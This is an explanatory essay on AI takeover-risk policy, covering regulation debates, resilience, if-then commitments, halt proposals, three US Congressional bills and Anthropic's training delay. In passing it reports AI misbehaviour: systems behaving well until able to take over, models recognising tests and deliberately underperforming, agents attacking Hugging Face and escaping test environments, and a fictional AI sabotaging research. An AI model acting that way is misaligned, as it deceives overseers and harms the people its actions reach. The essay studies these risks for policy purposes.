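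In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while requirements to register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks are process rules. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence and usually cost much less.

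The break-even formula supports them on cost, since a cheap measure can pass even at the low probability a sceptic would assign. The wilderness example shows why the evidence is worth paying for. Building without research was worth 18 and waiting for a perfect answer was worth 48, so the answer itself was worth up to 30. Economists call this the *value of information*, which is how much a decision is expected to improve if people learn something before making it. A report that could not change anyone's decision would have no such value.

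The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. The 2024 statement already said that a registry of capable models might help, and that transparency requirements would make risks easier to analyse. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* introduces a 2025 article in which Bommasani and a slightly larger group ask governments to speed up the search for evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect independent researchers. Casper and colleagues would make more of this compulsory, but both groups want governments to start now.

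Neither proposal fully deals with the possibility that an AI system would behave well until it could take over. Its developers could register it, test it and report honestly that nothing had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch. Even if every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 39% chance of nine successes in a row.

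## Which policies depend on which disputed steps

Governments can act on the risk of an AI takeover before settling whether one would happen. Someone who dismisses the takeover scenario entirely can still want companies to report dangerous failures. A worldwide halt to superintelligence development makes sense only to someone who believes much more of the scenario.

The table shows whether each of eight policies depends on each of four of the disputed claims. "No" means that there would be a reasonable case for the policy even if the claim were false.

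| Policy | AI will soon far surpass people | AI would seek power | AI could overcome governments | Takeover would mean extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | No | No | No | No |
| Outside testing | No | No | No | No |
| Security against theft of models | Partly | No | No | No |
| Limits on AI in weapons command | No | No | No | No |
| Spending on defence and recovery | No | No | No, and it helps more if the claim is false | No |
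| Requirements triggered by measured capabilities | Only once a model reaches the trigger | No | No | No |
| Approval before release | Partly | No | No | No |
| A halt to superintelligence | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |

The case for limiting AI in weapons command doesn't depend on AI going rogue, because mistakes can be dangerous too, as when American forces acted on a mistaken AI-assisted report and went after a Chinese ship. Security is worth paying for once a model can do something useful to a criminal or a foreign army, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence. Requiring approval before release makes sense if a single release could do serious, irreversible harm. Spending on defence is most useful if AI could not overcome governments, since it would achieve little against a system that could beat any defence.

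The entry for a halt is "mostly" in two columns because people can want a halt for other reasons. For example, a few people with an obedient superintelligence could rule everyone else, or humanity could gradually hand over control to AI systems that never sought it.

None of the policies depends on the claim about extinction. Anyone who thinks permanently losing control would be a catastrophe, even if everybody survived, has reason enough to prevent it. The claim mainly affects how much people should be willing to give up to prevent a takeover.

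Convincing officials that AI is about to become enormously powerful, without convincing them that it might have aims of its own, could make a race to build it more likely. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts into three camps. The first expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence. The second expects superintelligence just as soon, but thinks that whoever builds it first will control it and could easily disarm every rival. The third expects AI to take over many jobs but leave states and markets much as they are. (Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.) An official who shares the second camp's view has a strong reason to race for superintelligence.

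### Preparing to absorb harm

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of extinction risk. They set out an alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Since nobody can predict which harms will come, they want governments to act now to build *resilience*, which is society's ability to limit damage and recover from it.

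Their programme includes incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They want software developers and other defenders to use AI themselves. They also want to strengthen institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press.

Much of this defence lies outside the AI model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model cannot detect whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse will not work well. An email filter can check who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links lead.

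Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one leak or failure could do damage everywhere at once.

Resilience depends on powerful AI spreading slowly enough for defenders to adapt, and on people being able to control AI through monitoring and restricted access even if its aims are wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both assumptions, and objects to classing some risks as "speculative" and giving them lower priority. A country can rebuild its computer systems after a cyberattack, but after a successful AI takeover, people could recover only if the AI let them.

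The Hugging Face attack supports this objection, because it came mostly from an unreleased model during OpenAI's tests. Slow adoption by customers does not protect against a system that is dangerous before its release.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that leaving powerful AI to only one or two companies might be worse, because governments would then depend on those companies in the way that Cotra fears. Having many developers and well-defended computer systems would also make it harder for a rogue AI to gain resources. This is a good reply as long as the AI is weak enough for ordinary defences to slow it down. If the AI is much stronger, more developers might only mean more chances for one of them to lose control.

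### Agreeing in advance

Companies and governments can also decide now what they will do if AI reaches a certain level. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described such *if-then commitments* in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model can do something dangerous, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must wait if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent users from easily getting that help. Amadori and colleagues note that voluntary policies at Anthropic and OpenAI already treat help with biological weapons and cyberattacks as red lines.

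People who disagree about whether or when AI will reach a dangerous threshold can accept the same commitment to add protections if it does. A sceptic who thinks AI will never reach the threshold expects the rule to require little beyond testing, while a pessimist who expects AI to reach it next year gets the protections then. But both have to assume that tests will reveal the dangerous ability before it does any damage, that somebody knows which protections would be enough, and that the developer will wait until they are in place.

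Testing may be the weakest part of this. If each test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and the tests' errors are independent, three tests will all miss it less than 1% of the time. But the International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that does so could deliberately do badly on all three.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the science of assessing AI risk is so undeveloped that regulators would have to make contested judgements about which models to block. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, which officials could measure without judging how dangerous a model was.

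Even so, Lifland wants governments to be able to block a model, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Regulators could also set the threshold well below the level they think is dangerous, as engineers do with the weight limit on a bridge. This margin allows for measurement errors but helps less if a model hides its abilities. It also makes the rule harder for sceptics to accept, because a lower threshold would hold back more harmless models.

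### Stopping altogether

Yudkowsky and Soares think no defence would work against a superintelligence, so they want nobody to build one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they propose an international treaty to monitor powerful AI chips. They suggest making it illegal to keep even nine of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. They would also ban research into more efficient training, since it might eventually let someone build a dangerous system with very few chips. Countries in the treaty would have to be willing to destroy a data centre run in breach of the treaty if nothing else worked.

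In November 2025, researchers at their institute, MIRI, published a more detailed draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked chips and checked how they were used. People could keep using today's AI. The researchers thought the agreement would work if countries adopted it immediately, but they acknowledged that the political will did not exist and that technical progress could make it less effective.

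The case for the halt depends on more of the takeover story being true than the case for any other policy in the table. The halt would also work only if rival governments cooperated, inspectors found hidden chips, and enforcement didn't start a war. But the case for it doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving by a particular date. If superintelligence is fifty years away, the treaty would prevent less harm in the meantime, though its limits on training would still block useful AI.

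In a passage Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would have American companies resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down at home could not provide enough time without an agreement.

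This answers the objection that a pause must mean surrender, but the first step is still risky. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a three-month pause that failed to produce an agreement would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. How serious people consider that loss depends more on their view of AI's motives than on their view of China. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, would consider the loss small, but someone who thinks its builder would control it might consider the loss a disaster.

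The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even a large slowdown is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He says the driver should stop, and that Amodei's proposals amount to slowing down to 85. The comparison leaves out other AI developers. If a catastrophe caused by any one developer would take everyone with it, one developer can't make people safe by stopping alone, so Häggström's argument supports getting all developers to stop.

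Anthropic has suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The idea is loosely modeled on arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic said the leading companies would all have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a slowdown would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles and perhaps chips but would find it much harder to tell whether a company has found a better way to train AI.

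### What two opposing groups agreed on

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote the first draft.

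The two groups agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that tests will often miss AI systems' unintended aims. People should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned, and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They opposed letting current AI control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They wanted the law to make leading developers disclose their safety measures, and wanted independent auditors to examine systems during training and at its end. They also supported stronger protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and more technical expertise in government.

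They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that using AI to do AI research would produce an explosion at all, but they accept the precaution because secrecy would hamper oversight even if progress were gradual.

They still disagreed about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn slowly from the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* group thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade. They also thought monitoring and restricted access would fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor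 think alignment would help but trust other controls more.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They therefore don't offer resilience as a sufficient response to that case.

Some of the forecasts the signatories agreed on have already proved wrong. Everyone who signed expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and that before strong AGI, it would not work autonomously for long periods. Less than a year after they signed, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and agents had worked together for days on their attack on Hugging Face. The agreed policies didn't depend on these forecasts, and the case for them is, if anything, stronger now. But the statement recommends neither a halt nor limits on how fast AI may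 improve, and those policies become most attractive if progress is much faster than the signatories expected.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

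| Proposal | Who tests the models | What is distinctive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for what models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

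FRONTIER depends least on the disputed steps. The July version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It required the largest developers to publish their safety plans, undergo outside audits and report serious incidents. A legislator could support these requirements without accepting any claim about takeover, provided they thought companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own work.

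To support MONITOR, a legislator has to believe that a single release could do enough harm to justify checking it in advance. But approval before release does little to prevent a takeover that begins inside an AI company. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 starts sabotaging research without being publicly released. Under SAFE, evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release.

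SAFE is also the first of the bills to address the speed of progress directly. It would allow CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require people to oversee the work, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These powers make little sense unless AI might improve faster than people can check it. They come closer to halting AI development than anything in the other two bills, though regulators would not have to use them.

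SAFE was still a discussion draft, but it was the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. At the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, about three years' worth of progress would happen in those 18 months. If the bill became law in mid-2027, most of it would take effect at the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers before then.

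A company that says AI might kill everyone doesn't necessarily support the strictest rules proposed. Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a leaked draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might even make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### What six weeks buys

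On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reason was to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

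Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused training earlier in the year after incidents involving their agents. Fortune (2026) quoted a popular AI commentator who hoped that next time they would pause before anything went wrong. Amodei said no incident had prompted the November delay, so it came closer to what the commentator had hoped for.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay means the world reaches dangerous capabilities a median of 2 to 3 days later, or about one day later for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waited. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding improvements, and the new model can use them when training begins.

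Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two groups have estimated what such waiting periods would achieve if developers observed them throughout an intelligence explosion.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
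| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Not estimated separately | Not estimated separately | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | Not estimated |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the other figures come from Lifland. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. They explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

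In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait after each model would gain about a third of a year. If the time gained grew at a constant rate as the wait increased from 14 days to 60 and beyond, developers would have to wait about six months after each model to gain a full year.

These figures measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but the delay had other purposes too. Better security against theft could matter even if the date didn't move, and so could six weeks of alignment work, if it succeeded. A reader of Amodei's essay also pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. Still, the estimates are a good reason not to mistake the delay for a slowdown of the whole field. The delay relies on Anthropic finding and fixing problems in one model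 while its rivals continue.

### Which reasons to give

Steckler, who doubts that AI could defeat armies, also thinks that talking about takeover is bad politics, because he expects policymakers and national security professionals to dismiss dramatic scenarios. Poorly controlled AI is already dangerous, especially in armed forces, and he argues that many safeguards against that danger would also reduce the more extreme risks. Advocates would therefore do better to focus on the existing danger.

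SAFE's sponsors presented their bill in a way that fits this advice. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs spoke of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy, the Republican, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Beyer mentioned recent incidents and experts' warnings. None of them mentioned takeover or extinction.

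Other politicians were less cautious. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years, and he later introduced MONITOR. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter to the Senate that cited the summer's incidents and "plausibly existential risks". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that, a week after Coxon's resignation, a Republican and a Democratic senator were pressing their leaders to hold a vote on an AI bill.

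So talk of extinction does not put off every official. But Steckler was mainly worried about the ones who stay silent, including people in the military, and senators who already wanted to regulate AI are a poor guide to how those officials react. The warnings also came soon after the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings or the attack persuaded anybody. A better test would give similar officials different arguments for the same bill.

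Those who want to keep talking about takeover can reply that nearer dangers justify only weaker measures, and the arithmetic supports them in the case of a halt. Suppose AI-assisted cyberattacks have a 50% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, for an expected loss of $500 billion. Preventing a tenth of that loss would be worth $50 billion, which could pay for a great deal of testing and security. But preventing all of it would be worth only $500 billion, so anyone who wants a halt that would cost $3 trillion has to argue that the expected loss is much larger.

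The reply works less well for measures between reporting and a halt. In July, right after the OpenAI hack, members of the House unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). SAFE's sponsors also cite recent incidents in support of their bill, yet it would allow limits on how fast AI improves. A strong power can impose little burden if the government rarely uses it. Officials who accepted such a power because of hacking might still be reluctant to use it against a company whose models had not hacked anyone.

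Legislators' reasons for passing a law also affect what they put in it. If they are worried about harm to customers, they may regulate the models that companies release but not the ones that do research inside the company. If they are worried about hacking, they may be satisfied once companies have secured their test environments, and a later Congress could repeal the rules because the problem seemed to be solved.
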